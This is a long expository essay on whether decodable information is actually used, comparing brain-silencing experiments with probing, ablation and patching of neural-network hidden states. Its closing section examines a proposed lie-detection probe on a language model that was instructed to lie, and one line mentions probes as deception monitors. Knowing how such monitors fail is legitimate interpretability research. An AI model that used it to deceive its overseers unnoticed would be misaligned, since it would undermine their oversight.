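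The experiment by Jeurissen and colleagues is good evidence that LIP influences choices, but not that it adds up evidence about motion. The bias in the monkeys' choices resembles spatial neglect, in which a person with damage to one side of the brain ignores things on the opposite side. A monkey that undervalued one target would show the same bias even if its evidence about motion were intact. Losing that evidence might be expected to make the monkeys less sensitive to motion, but the effects on sensitivity were inconsistent. Jeurissen and colleagues answer that LIP in the other hemisphere also represents the evidence for both targets, so silencing one side would mainly cause a bias. If they are right, the bias could come from either losing evidence about motion or undervaluing one target.

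A more specific prediction can help separate such accounts. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* tests whether the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, detects when there is enough evidence to stop deliberating. If it does, silencing one side should make choices towards the affected target require more evidence, which would change reaction times as well as choices. In a model fitted to both, the required level of evidence rose by 31.9%.

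### The choice of task

Another reply is that LIP matters in tasks other than the one Katz and colleagues used. In their experiment, the silenced part of the visual field contained an eye-movement target but not the moving dots. According to *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions*, David Freedman's group had monkeys sort moving dots into learned categories and answer with their hands. The group found that silencing LIP interfered with how the monkeys evaluated the dots. Jeurissen and colleagues add that Katz and colleagues used conspicuous motion pulses, which may have given monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence over time.

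Whether a task requires a brain area can also depend on how the animal responds. In *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, researchers silenced part of LIP while two animals chose between targets with either their eyes or their hands, and concluded that its role depends largely on which they used. How long a task requires V1 also varies. In *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex*, silencing V1 in mice from 200 milliseconds after a stimulus changed impaired performance only in sessions where the mice responded slowly.

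It is reasonable to conclude from these results that LIP is not needed for judging motion under the conditions Katz and colleagues tested, but not that it has no role in decisions. But the claim that an area uses a signal becomes untestable if its defenders respond to every negative result by saying that other areas compensated or that a different task would have shown an effect. They need to say in advance which areas would have to be silenced, or which task used, for an effect to appear.

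### Choice signals in silenced cortex

In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) recorded from MT in two monkeys that were judging motion and from V4 in two that were judging shapes, and silenced the cells around the electrodes with muscimol. The cells stopped spiking, so they no longer sent signals to other cells, and the monkeys' judgements got worse. But the electrodes still picked up fluctuating voltages, which largely reflect the signals arriving from elsewhere.

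Those voltages still predicted the monkeys' choices. In the low-gamma range, 30 to 70 cycles a second, choice probability in MT was 0.517 before the injection and 0.518 after it, both slightly but reliably above the chance level of 0.5. The silenced cells could not pass signals on, so their activity cannot have produced this link. Hou and colleagues attribute the link to input that is related to the decision but does not affect the decision through MT.

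Faster voltages, from 70 to 150 cycles a second, stopped predicting the choice once the cells were silent. In V4, a classifier could still use them to identify the shape about as well as before (61.6% accuracy, compared with 62.6%), even though the tissue had stopped transmitting. In MT, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 51.9%, too close to chance to be very informative. Hou and colleagues take the loss of the choice signal at these frequencies as support for a causal role. But we would also expect this loss if spikes generate much of the fast voltage, whatever other areas do with those spikes.

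### Decoding and silencing across the mouse cortex

Katz and colleagues compared two areas, while Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, made the comparison across the whole upper surface of the cortex. Their mice saw gratings on the left, the right, both sides or neither. The mice had to turn a wheel to bring the grating with higher contrast to the centre, or keep the wheel still if there was no grating.

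The researchers imaged activity across the cortex and tested what they could decode at each point. They could decode the presence of a grating from the visual cortex and from the secondary motor cortex, a frontal area. Activity nearly everywhere predicted whether the mouse was about to move, most strongly in the primary motor and somatosensory cortex. But the researchers could not decode from the images which way the mouse would turn the wheel.

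The researchers then silenced 52 sites, one at a time, by shining a laser through the skull to activate inhibitory neurons. When the gratings on both sides were equal, silencing visual cortex in one hemisphere made mice choose the grating on the opposite side 35% less often. Silencing the secondary motor cortex reduced those choices by 22%. The bias was larger at sites where the researchers could decode the grating more accurately, but how well they could decode an upcoming movement did not predict the bias. Silencing the primary motor or somatosensory cortex did not change how often mice moved, though silencing the primary motor cortex made them turn the wheel about 21% more slowly.

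This fits the earlier calculation that a signal found almost everywhere is weak evidence about any one area. It also shows that decoding can be a good guide to whether the brain uses a signal, at least for the stimulus in this task. The timing supports this link between decoding and use. Brief laser pulses impaired choices when they silenced the visual cortex up to 130 milliseconds after the gratings appeared, or the secondary motor cortex between 52 and 174 milliseconds after. In each area, the period ended around the time when decoding was best.

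Zatka-Haas and colleagues also fitted a model to the imaging data and used it to predict what silencing would do. Let V_L and V_R be activity in left and right visual cortex, and M_L and M_R activity in left and right secondary motor cortex. The evidence for choosing the left or right grating is

Z_left = a_left + v_c V_R + v_i V_L + m_c M_R + m_i M_L
Z_right = a_right + v_c V_L + v_i V_R + m_c M_L + m_i M_R

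Here v_c and m_c are the weights for the hemisphere opposite the grating, v_i and m_i are the weights for the hemisphere on the same side, and a_left and a_right are constants. The odds of choosing a side rather than keeping still are e^Z, where Z is the value for that side.

In the fitted model, v_c was positive and v_i negative, while m_c and m_i were both positive. If a single grating appears on the left, setting V_R to zero lowers the evidence for left and raises the evidence for right, so the mouse should make more wrong turns. Setting M_R to zero lowers the evidence for both, so the mouse should miss more gratings without making more wrong turns. A further silencing experiment gave results similar to these predictions, although the researchers had fitted the weights without any silencing data. This match is better evidence for how later areas combine the signals than a drop in accuracy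 would be.

The negative results are less certain because Zatka-Haas and colleagues silenced only one site at a time. The other hemisphere may have compensated, or a movement signal spread over many areas may have survived the loss of one. Light also scatters beyond its target. In *Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions*, a later study that also used 52 sites, the researchers expected the laser to affect tissue about 1 mm away. In *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III*, inhibition spread beyond the single column of cortex the researchers targeted. The maps can therefore be used to show that visual cortex as a whole is involved, but not that V1 or any one of its neighbours is.

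### Choosing the cells, the pathway or the rhythm

To test a particular code, experimenters must change one feature of the activity and leave the others alone. Electrodes are too crude for this in mouse V1 because cells that prefer different orientations are mixed together, and a current would activate all of them. With holographic optogenetics, researchers can first record which cells respond to which grating, then aim separate spots of light at the cells they choose.

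In 2019, James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues used this method in mice that had learned to tell two grating orientations apart. When they activated a group of cells that preferred one orientation, the mice responded as they would to that grating. Also that year, Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues activated just two well-connected cells from a group that normally responded to a rewarded grating. This could reactivate the whole group and improve the mice's performance, while activating unselective cells made it worse. In both studies, stimulating selected cells could produce the learned response with no grating on the screen.

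These experiments show more than stimulating a column in MT does, because the effect depended on *which* cells fired, not just on how much activity there was in one place. But the activity spread to other cells with similar preferences, so the cells the experimenters stimulated were not the only ones guiding the mouse. The experiments also don't show whether later areas respond to the cells' firing rates or to the timing of their spikes.

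Stimulation can also test how later areas combine signals. In *How Is a Sensory Map Read Out?* (1997), Groh, Born and Newsome stimulated MT while monkeys followed a moving target with their eyes, to compare several rules the eye-movement system might use to extract the target's velocity. If the target moves up and the stimulated cells prefer rightward motion, a system that averages the two signals should move the eyes diagonally, while one that uses only the stronger signal should move them up or to the right.

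Optogenetics can also isolate the pathway from one area to another. The review *Playing the electric light orchestra* explains that researchers can target only the neurons that send fibres to a particular structure. For instance, they could silence the V1 cells that project to V2 and spare those that project to MT. If V2's response to a grating then changed, they could conclude that the response depends on that pathway, but they could not tell from this experiment alone which feature of the signal V2 was using.

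Vincenzo Romei, Jon Driver and colleagues (2011) applied TMS to one brain area at different frequencies while people looked at large letters made up of small ones. De-Wit and colleagues report that faster pulses favoured perception of the small letters and slower pulses favoured the large ones. General disruption would not easily explain these opposite effects. Because the area stayed the same, the result is evidence that rhythm matters as well as location.

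An effect of pulse frequency on how people perceive small and large letters does not establish that the brain uses those rhythms to signal "small" and "large". Frequency is hard to vary on its own, because a faster train of pulses either contains more pulses or ends sooner. The pulses also affect a large population of neurons and may influence areas connected to it. A rhythm could change which details a person notices by shifting attention, without carrying any information about the letters.

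## Studies that decode from the hidden states of neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks ask the same question as neuroscientists, but with much better instruments. A language model, for example, is a network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers into a new list, using weights learned in training and usually a nonlinear step. The list at an intermediate layer is called a *hidden state* and often contains several thousand numbers.

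A *probe* is a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from hidden states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, as Kamitani and Tong's decoder does with voxel responses. The person who trains the probe is again the receiver, and the network's later layers correspond to the rest of the brain.

The network gives the experimenter two advantages. She can record every number in a hidden state exactly, so nobody has to argue about what a voxel averages. She also knows every weight, including those of the *readout*, the last step of the computation. For each token v in the vocabulary, the readout computes a score called a *logit*:

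ℓ_v = h · w_v

Here h is the final hidden state, w_v is the readout's list of weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction. This formula is the exact rule the receiver applies to the hidden state, whereas neuroscientists can only guess how a V2 neuron combines its inputs from V1.

The receiver of an earlier hidden state is all the remaining layers, which an experimenter can run but cannot describe briefly. Most probing studies therefore use a simple classifier as a stand-in for this receiver, as neuroscientists do.

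In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear probe on each layer of networks that recognise objects. The deeper the layer, the better a linear boundary separated the categories. A layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the layer before it, so the improvement came from a change in the information's format. Alain and Bengio attribute this change to the training objective, which requires the categories to be linearly separable at the last layer. The result is good evidence that successive layers make categories easier to use, but it doesn't show which of the other properties a probe can find affect the output.

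### Probes that learn random labels

A probe might also succeed because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

For comparison, they built a *control task*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a tag at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "run" drew the tag for adjectives, it counted as an adjective in every sentence. These labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

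selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 internal units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 internal units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one does nearly as well on nonsense tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's hidden states organise words by grammar. Testing on new sentences does not reveal this problem, because most of their words also occurred in training.

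Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which may explain its slightly higher score.

Other researchers disputed the design of control tasks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task. A control task is therefore a poor imitation of a linguistic task, because the best model for it just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the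 least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite.

According to the paper, the problem is the assumption that hidden states cannot contain information about random labels, which is indeed too strong. Once the experimenter has assigned each word a random tag, the word determines the tag, so a hidden state that identifies the word also carries full information about the tag. Selectivity therefore compares how easily a probe can extract two kinds of information that are both present. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction more directly. They estimate how many bits it takes to describe the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, which penalises a probe that needs a complicated rule or a lot of data.

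Control tasks are still used, and they work best when they target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when the researchers copied them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled labels, which rules out position as the whole explanation.

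The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden state encodes the property. This is reasonable, but a network can encode a property that its output does not depend on.

### A property the task does not need

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this possibility by controlling what a network needed to learn. The experiments mainly used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers arranged the training examples so that a grammatical property, such as tense, did not help the model choose the answer. Probes could still decode the property from the trained networks.

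Part of the explanation was that the networks started from word vectors that other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text, and these vectors already contained the property. The researchers therefore also built artificial tasks. As Ivanova and colleagues summarise the result, a probe could decode a property that experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs. The task did not reward the network for keeping this property.

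This is more direct evidence against the decoder's dictum than the orientation dispute provides, because the experimenters designed the task and knew that the property was irrelevant to it. But a property that is irrelevant to the correct answer could still affect the answers of a badly trained network, and a probe would not reveal whether it did.

### What a probe is for

Ivanova and colleagues think that much of the argument about good and bad probes arises because researchers don't say what they want to find out. They identify two choices in designing a probe. The first is its *direction*, since a decoder predicts the property from the activity, while an *encoder* predicts the activity from the property. The second is its *expressivity*, meaning how complicated a rule it may use.

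Decoding can show that a property is recoverable from a layer's activity, but not how much of the activity the property explains. An encoder, which predicts the activity from the property, can measure this. Suppose a layer's activity depends almost entirely on how words sound and only slightly on grammar. A decoder might recover both perfectly, but an encoder would show that sound explains most of the activity and grammar explains little, which suggests that the layer processes sound more than grammar.

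Ivanova and colleagues match these choices to five research goals:

| Goal | Direction | Expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a property is predictable at all | Decoder | No limit |
| Compare two sets of properties as descriptions of the activity | Encoder | No limit, if the two sets are similarly complex |
| Find activity to alter in an intervention | Either | No limit |
| Find out whether later stages could use the property | Decoder | Whatever the later stages can compute |
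| Discover how the activity is organised | Either | As simple as the proposed organisation |

Someone who wants to use a probe to monitor for deception may need to meet only the goal in the top row. Comparing sets of properties can also mislead, because a list of every letter in a sentence would predict a network's activity very well without explaining it.

Usability is the goal closest to de-Wit and colleagues' question. Ivanova and colleagues doubt that a linear probe, the standard choice, suits this goal, because most of the steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear. The readout is the exception, since each logit is a weighted sum of the final hidden state. A linear probe trained on that state therefore has exactly the same form as the readout itself. The two can differ only in their weights, and researchers can inspect both sets.

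### Subject number in early training

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. The models had to continue phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The correct verb is "are", because "keys" is plural, but the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular and might lead the model to choose "is".

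They call information *available* if a linear probe can decode it from the hidden state, and *natively expressed* if the model's own readout gives the correct verb the higher logit. The readout's preference depends on one quantity, the margin:

margin = h · (w_are − w_is)

Information can be available in a hidden state without being expressed in the model's output. Suppose the hidden state has two entries. The first is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the second is always 0.3. A probe can decode whether the subject is plural from the first entry without error. If w_are − w_is is (0, 1), the margin is 0.3 for every sentence, so the model always prefers "are" and is right only for plural subjects. If training changes w_are − w_is to (1, 1), the margin becomes 1.3 for plurals and −0.7 for singulars. The model is then right every time, although the hidden states have not changed.

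By step 512, about 0.4% of the way through training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a probe could decode subject number almost perfectly from the final hidden state. The model's own readout was still at chance. Probes trained only on the words of the prompt, or on random numbers, stayed near chance, so neither the wording of the prompt nor the probe's flexibility explains the first probe's accuracy.

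This is the clearest case so far of potential information that its receiver does not use for a particular purpose. In Pythia's transformer design, later tokens draw on the states of earlier layers but not on the final hidden state, so the readout is that state's only receiver. An experimenter recording from V1 can never be this certain, because V1 has many targets and the experimenter can record from only a few.

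It is less clear why the readout lagged. He and colleagues tried combining hidden states from one point in training with readouts from another. In the 1-billion-parameter model, later readouts improved the prediction of ordinary text from early hidden states, which suggests that the readout had lagged behind the hidden states. But on the agreement task in the larger model, none of the intermediate readouts they tried got above chance with the step-512 states. Apparently the hidden states also had to change before any of those readouts would work.

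In a related result, replacing the smaller model's readout at step 1,000 with the finished model's readout raised agreement accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. But when the researchers rotated the new readout to line up as closely as possible with the original, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The gain therefore depended on how the two readouts happened to be oriented.

They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. On a task about how common the next word was, the gap between probe and output closed by step 2,048 with the slowest readout and by step 1,024 with the faster ones. The models ended up with nearly the same overall performance. Changing how fast the readout learned changed when the information appeared in the output, though each condition had only one run and the models were far smaller than current ones. In the larger Pythia models, too, the gap appeared mostly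 early in training, and on several tasks the output caught up with the probe.

### Wrong answers and informative logits

The agreement experiment compared two logits out of tens of thousands, so subject number might have affected the others. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain why this matters. Let Z be the correct answer, R the final hidden state, S the logits of the possible answers, and Ẑ the answer with the highest logit. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, so the data processing inequality gives

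I(Z; Ẑ) ≤ I(Z; S) ≤ I(Z; R)

A probe that is more accurate than the model's answers shows that there is a gap between the two ends of this chain, but not at which step it arises.

Their example makes the point with almost no machinery. Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the hidden state is simply Z. The logit for answer 0 is always 0, and the logit for answer 1 is Z − 2:

| Correct answer Z | Logit for 0 | Logit for 1 | Model's answer |
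|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, because its second logit is either −2 or −1, both less than 0. Its answer therefore shares 0 bits with Z. But adding 2 to the second logit recovers Z exactly, so the logits share the full 1 bit with Z, as the hidden state does. A probe of the hidden state is right on every trial that the model gets wrong. The readout passes on the correct answer, and only the choice of the highest logit loses it. Someone who saw the probe succeed where the model failed might wrongly conclude that the readout had discarded the answer.

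Even that loss depends on how the answer is chosen. Language models often pick a token at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to each logit. In the example, the model would then answer 1 about 12% of the time when Z is 0 and 27% of the time when Z is 1, so the answer would share about 0.03 bits of information with Z. The network and its logits are the same in both cases, and only the rule for choosing the answer differs.

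Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for this pattern in a real model. Their prompts paired several names with tasks, added distracting text, and then asked for the task paired with one of the names. In the fully trained Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, a probe of an intermediate layer identified the right task on 95.3% of the trials that the model got wrong. Choosing at random among the six tasks in the prompt would be right about 17% of the time.

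They then trained one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the logits, and compared them on new prompts. If the readout had discarded the answer, the hidden-state decoder should have done better. There was no detectable difference on the 193 trials that the fully trained model got wrong. But the decoders identified the task on only 14.0% and 18.1% of those trials, and each had just 20 training examples per possible answer. Because both decoders usually failed, comparing them gives little evidence about where information goes. The researchers describe the test as exploratory and conclude only that the gap between probe and answer does not establish a bottleneck at the readout.

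Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, followed information along the same chain in three models that answer questions about pictures. They showed each model a scene and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as whether it contained a blue sphere. Probes on the best layer's hidden states recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours of objects they had not asked about. The logits for "yes" and "no" carried mainly information about things that affected the answer, such as how much visual noise they had added to the picture.

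Probes given more of the highest logits could also recover the sphere's size and material, which were irrelevant to the question. So decoding a property from the logits does not establish that the property influenced the answer either. The extra detail may have other uses, since a model that answers follow-up questions needs to retain more about a picture than a single answer requires.

### Random networks and a dead salmon

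In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to identify the people's emotions. Their analysis found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain. Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* explains that the images contained about 130,000 voxels, and with so many tests some will come out positive by chance.

An analysis with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 per voxel will yield about 130 false positives from 130,000 voxels of pure noise. The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, each voxel must pass a threshold of 0.05 / 130,000, or about 1 in 2.6 million.

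Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same kind of problem. As a counterpart to the salmon, they used BERT, a language model, with its learned weights replaced by random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Several did at the usual 5% threshold, because they deliberately did not correct for the number of tests. A probe trained on the random network's hidden states also predicted the sentiment of reviews better than chance.

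These two results have different causes. The individually weak correlations are like the salmon's voxels, and the researchers expect them to disappear after a standard correction. The probe's success is probably real. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so a review containing "wonderful" still produces different numbers from one containing "terrible", and a probe can learn which numbers correspond to positive reviews and which to negative ones. The hidden states therefore carry information about sentiment, even though the network has learned nothing about reviews.

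To find out what a trained network adds, Méloux and colleagues compare its probe with probes on many randomised copies. With B copies, the probability of doing as well by chance is estimated as

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

so 100 copies allow a value as low as 1/101, or about 0.01. An earlier version of the paper used 20 copies. In that version, probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT but did not reliably beat the randomised copies at any. Probes for parts of speech did beat them, though only in the middle layers. The comparison can therefore confirm some findings as well as remove others.

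In a test on geography, the conclusion depended on the choice of comparison. Researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's hidden states as it processed their names. The word vectors that enter the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation. With randomised layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better than that. Guessing would explain none of the variation, so a researcher who compared the final layer only with guessing would credit the layers with geographic information that was mostly present in their input.

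Testing a probe on more examples can show whether its score is due to luck, but not whether the network uses the pattern the probe found. Suppose a probe scores 55% on 100 test examples where guessing would score 50%. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the result could easily be luck. If it is, the score will drift back towards 50% as the researchers add examples. If the pattern is real, the score will stay near 55%, and with 10,000 examples it will be ten times the margin of error above chance. A researcher who confuses decoding with use will then be more confident that the network uses the pattern, even though the extra examples don't test that.

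Comparing a trained network with a randomised one also does not show whether the network uses the information a probe decodes, because a network can learn information before it uses it. On several of He and colleagues' agreement tests, probes for subject number were near chance in the untrained model and accurate early in training, when the readout still could not choose the right verb. The comparison would correctly show that the model had learned subject number, but at that stage subject number made no difference to which verb the model preferred.

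## Studies that intervene on the hidden states of neural networks

To find out whether a network uses a property, an experimenter can change the hidden state and run the remaining layers again. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, worked out what such an experiment has to establish before anyone can say that a language model represents the property. She proposed three criteria, all relative to a task that the model performs:

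1. The hidden states carry information about the property.
2. The model uses that information to perform the task.
3. A hidden state can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

If a probe can predict a property from a network's hidden states on new inputs, that is enough to establish that the states carry information about the property. To test whether the model uses this information, Harding would change a hidden state so that probes become less certain about the property while their predictions about other properties stay the same. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "The man with the children". Removing the information about whether the subject is singular or plural should bring both verbs close to 50%. A shift to 99% for "was" and 1% for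 "were" might also count as worse performance, but it would not be evidence that the model had been using the subject's number, because the singular verb would still be far more likely.

An experimenter can test for misrepresentation by correcting a hidden state instead of degrading it. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher thinks this happens because BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the hidden state until probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT rate the sentence as more grammatical.

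Harding presents these tests as ideals that real experiments only approximate. Researchers can't train a probe for every other property, so she suggests controlling for those that appear in rival explanations. They also don't know exactly how the later layers decode a property, so she recommends using several different probes as stand-ins for those layers.

Other philosophers accept the information and use criteria but question the rest. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful in explanations. It also leaves out the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the misrepresentation criterion redundant for deciding when a model has beliefs.

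### Ablation, steering and patching

Most experiments use one of three operations, which the invented network from the subject-number example can illustrate. Its hidden state is (1, 0.3) for a plural subject and (−1, 0.3) for a singular one, and a positive margin favours "are". The network's output depends on the subject's number when the readout weights are (1, 1), but not when they are (0, 1).

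Let u be a direction of length 1, here (1, 0), and h the hidden state. *Ablation* removes whatever h has along u:

h − (h · u)u

*Steering* adds an amount α that the experimenter chooses:

h + αu

*Patching* copies the amount from a run on another input, the source:

h + (h_source · u − h · u)u

For a sentence with a singular subject, the three operations give these margins:

| Operation | Hidden state | Margin, weights (0, 1) | Margin, weights (1, 1) |
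|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0.3) | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Ablation | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Steering with α = 2 | (1, 0.3) | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Patching from a plural sentence | (1, 0.3) | 0.3 | 1.3 |

A probe decodes number perfectly whichever weights the readout has, but the interventions change the margin only when the readout uses number.

Steering and patching give the same result here because α happens to be 2. An experimenter could steer with α = 50, which would produce a hidden state unlike any that the network normally computes. Patching is less likely to produce such a state because it uses an amount that the network computed. Researchers can also patch the whole hidden state at one token, without choosing a direction.

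### Amnesic probing and Othello-GPT

Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) combined probing with ablation in a method called *amnesic probing*. They train a linear classifier to decode a property, such as part of speech, from a language model's hidden states, remove the direction the classifier relies on, and train another classifier on what remains. They repeat this until linear classifiers can no longer decode the property, then measure how much worse the model has become at predicting words. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the study found that how well a probe performs need not correlate with how important the property is to the task.

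In the example with two sets of weights, a probe's accuracy depends on how the hidden states differ between plural and singular subjects, while the damage from ablation depends on what the later weights do with that difference. But removing a property completely often means removing many directions, which may also carry other information. A large drop in performance is therefore convincing evidence that the network uses the property only if removing the same number of random directions causes a smaller drop.

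Networks that classify pictures show a similar mismatch. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that removing the units that respond most selectively to a category, which probes pick out as important, reduced performance only slightly, and not in every case. In four networks, a combination of a unit's selectivity and its average activity better predicted the loss in performance.

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which editing a decoded property worked. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture pieces by trapping them between two of their own. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses Othello-GPT as an example of probing, in which a separate classifier predicts the state of a given square from the model's activations.

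Li and colleagues then changed the hidden states until the probe decoded a different piece on a chosen square. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the edited board. A move is legal in Othello only if it captures a piece, so changing one piece makes some moves legal and others illegal. General damage to the network could make it predict illegal moves, but would be very unlikely to produce the right new set. The result therefore meets Harding's requirement that the output change in an expected way.

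The experiment also shows how much a probe's results depend on the experimenter's categories. Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to decode whether a piece was black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. A piece's colour is an exclusive-or of whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can recover an exclusive-or.

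### Counting objects in pictures

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares patching and probing in the same network, a vision transformer. This kind of network divides a picture into squares and computes a hidden state, or token, for each one. It also has a CLS token, which collects information from the whole picture and supplies the answer. Huang and Chang trained the network to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on a plain background, and it learned to do so without error.

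In one study, researchers took a picture with two objects, A and B, and made a second version without B. They ran the network on both pictures and copied tokens from one run to the other, one layer at a time. In the early layers, copying B's token into the run without B changed the network's count from 1 to 2, as expected.

In the middle layers, copying A's token from the two-object run also changed the answer from 1 to 2, although A was already in both pictures. By then, A's token must have picked up something about the rest of the picture. Yet linear probes could not recover the exact count from object tokens at that depth. In the final layers, the pattern reversed:

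| Token | Layers | Linear probe for the count | Patching changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weak | Yes |
| Object | Final | Over 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Over 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Over 90% | Yes |

The answer comes from the CLS token, so once that token stops taking in information from the object tokens, they can hold a perfect count without affecting the answer. In the final layers, the object tokens are therefore like a neuron whose outgoing fibres have been cut. The CLS token in the middle layers is harder to interpret. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers are still writing new information into it, which would override the count they copied, but they call this explanation preliminary.

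The evidence for tokens that are causal but hard to decode is weaker than it looks. If copying a token changes the answer, the token must differ between the two runs, so some decoder could tell the runs apart. The probes were also given a harder test than the patches, because a probe had to choose among ten counts, while a patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. In another test, Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's token from a picture with three objects into a run with the rectangle alone. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The token may have carried something like "there are other objects", which a probe trained to detect it might have decoded.

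### A truthfulness probe and a robot's progress

Tiwari and colleagues tested a probe, a single direction in the hidden state, that other researchers had proposed for detecting lies. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, 1,600 factual statements and told it to lie about whether each was true or false. The probe gives the true statement a higher score than the false one in 98% of true-false pairs.

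To see which parts of this direction mattered, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of directions from a fixed dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is one of 16,384 directions, called features, and fᵢ is its activity, which is zero for most features on any given input. The features were ranked by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in their activity would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

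Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. The contrast was smaller when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Ablation then flipped 12.2% of answers for features high on both lists, 8.5% for features high only for the probe and 1.0% for random features.

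Ablating the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction contains something that affects the output and the probe is more than a correlate. The features most aligned with the probe are not necessarily responsible, because alignment ignores how active a feature is, and subtracting fᵢdᵢ does nothing when fᵢ is zero. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by both activity and alignment, ablating them flipped 17.6% of answers. *Much Easier Said Than Done* similarly found that selectivity predicts damage better when combined with activity.

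The evidence that the features concern truth is weaker. In a test on 800 statements, ablating the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, which the researchers take as a sign that the features push the model towards "True". But the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times, so about 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" answers changed, a much smaller difference than in the raw counts. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so ablation did not make the model more honest. A general preference for the word "True" could produce the same pattern.

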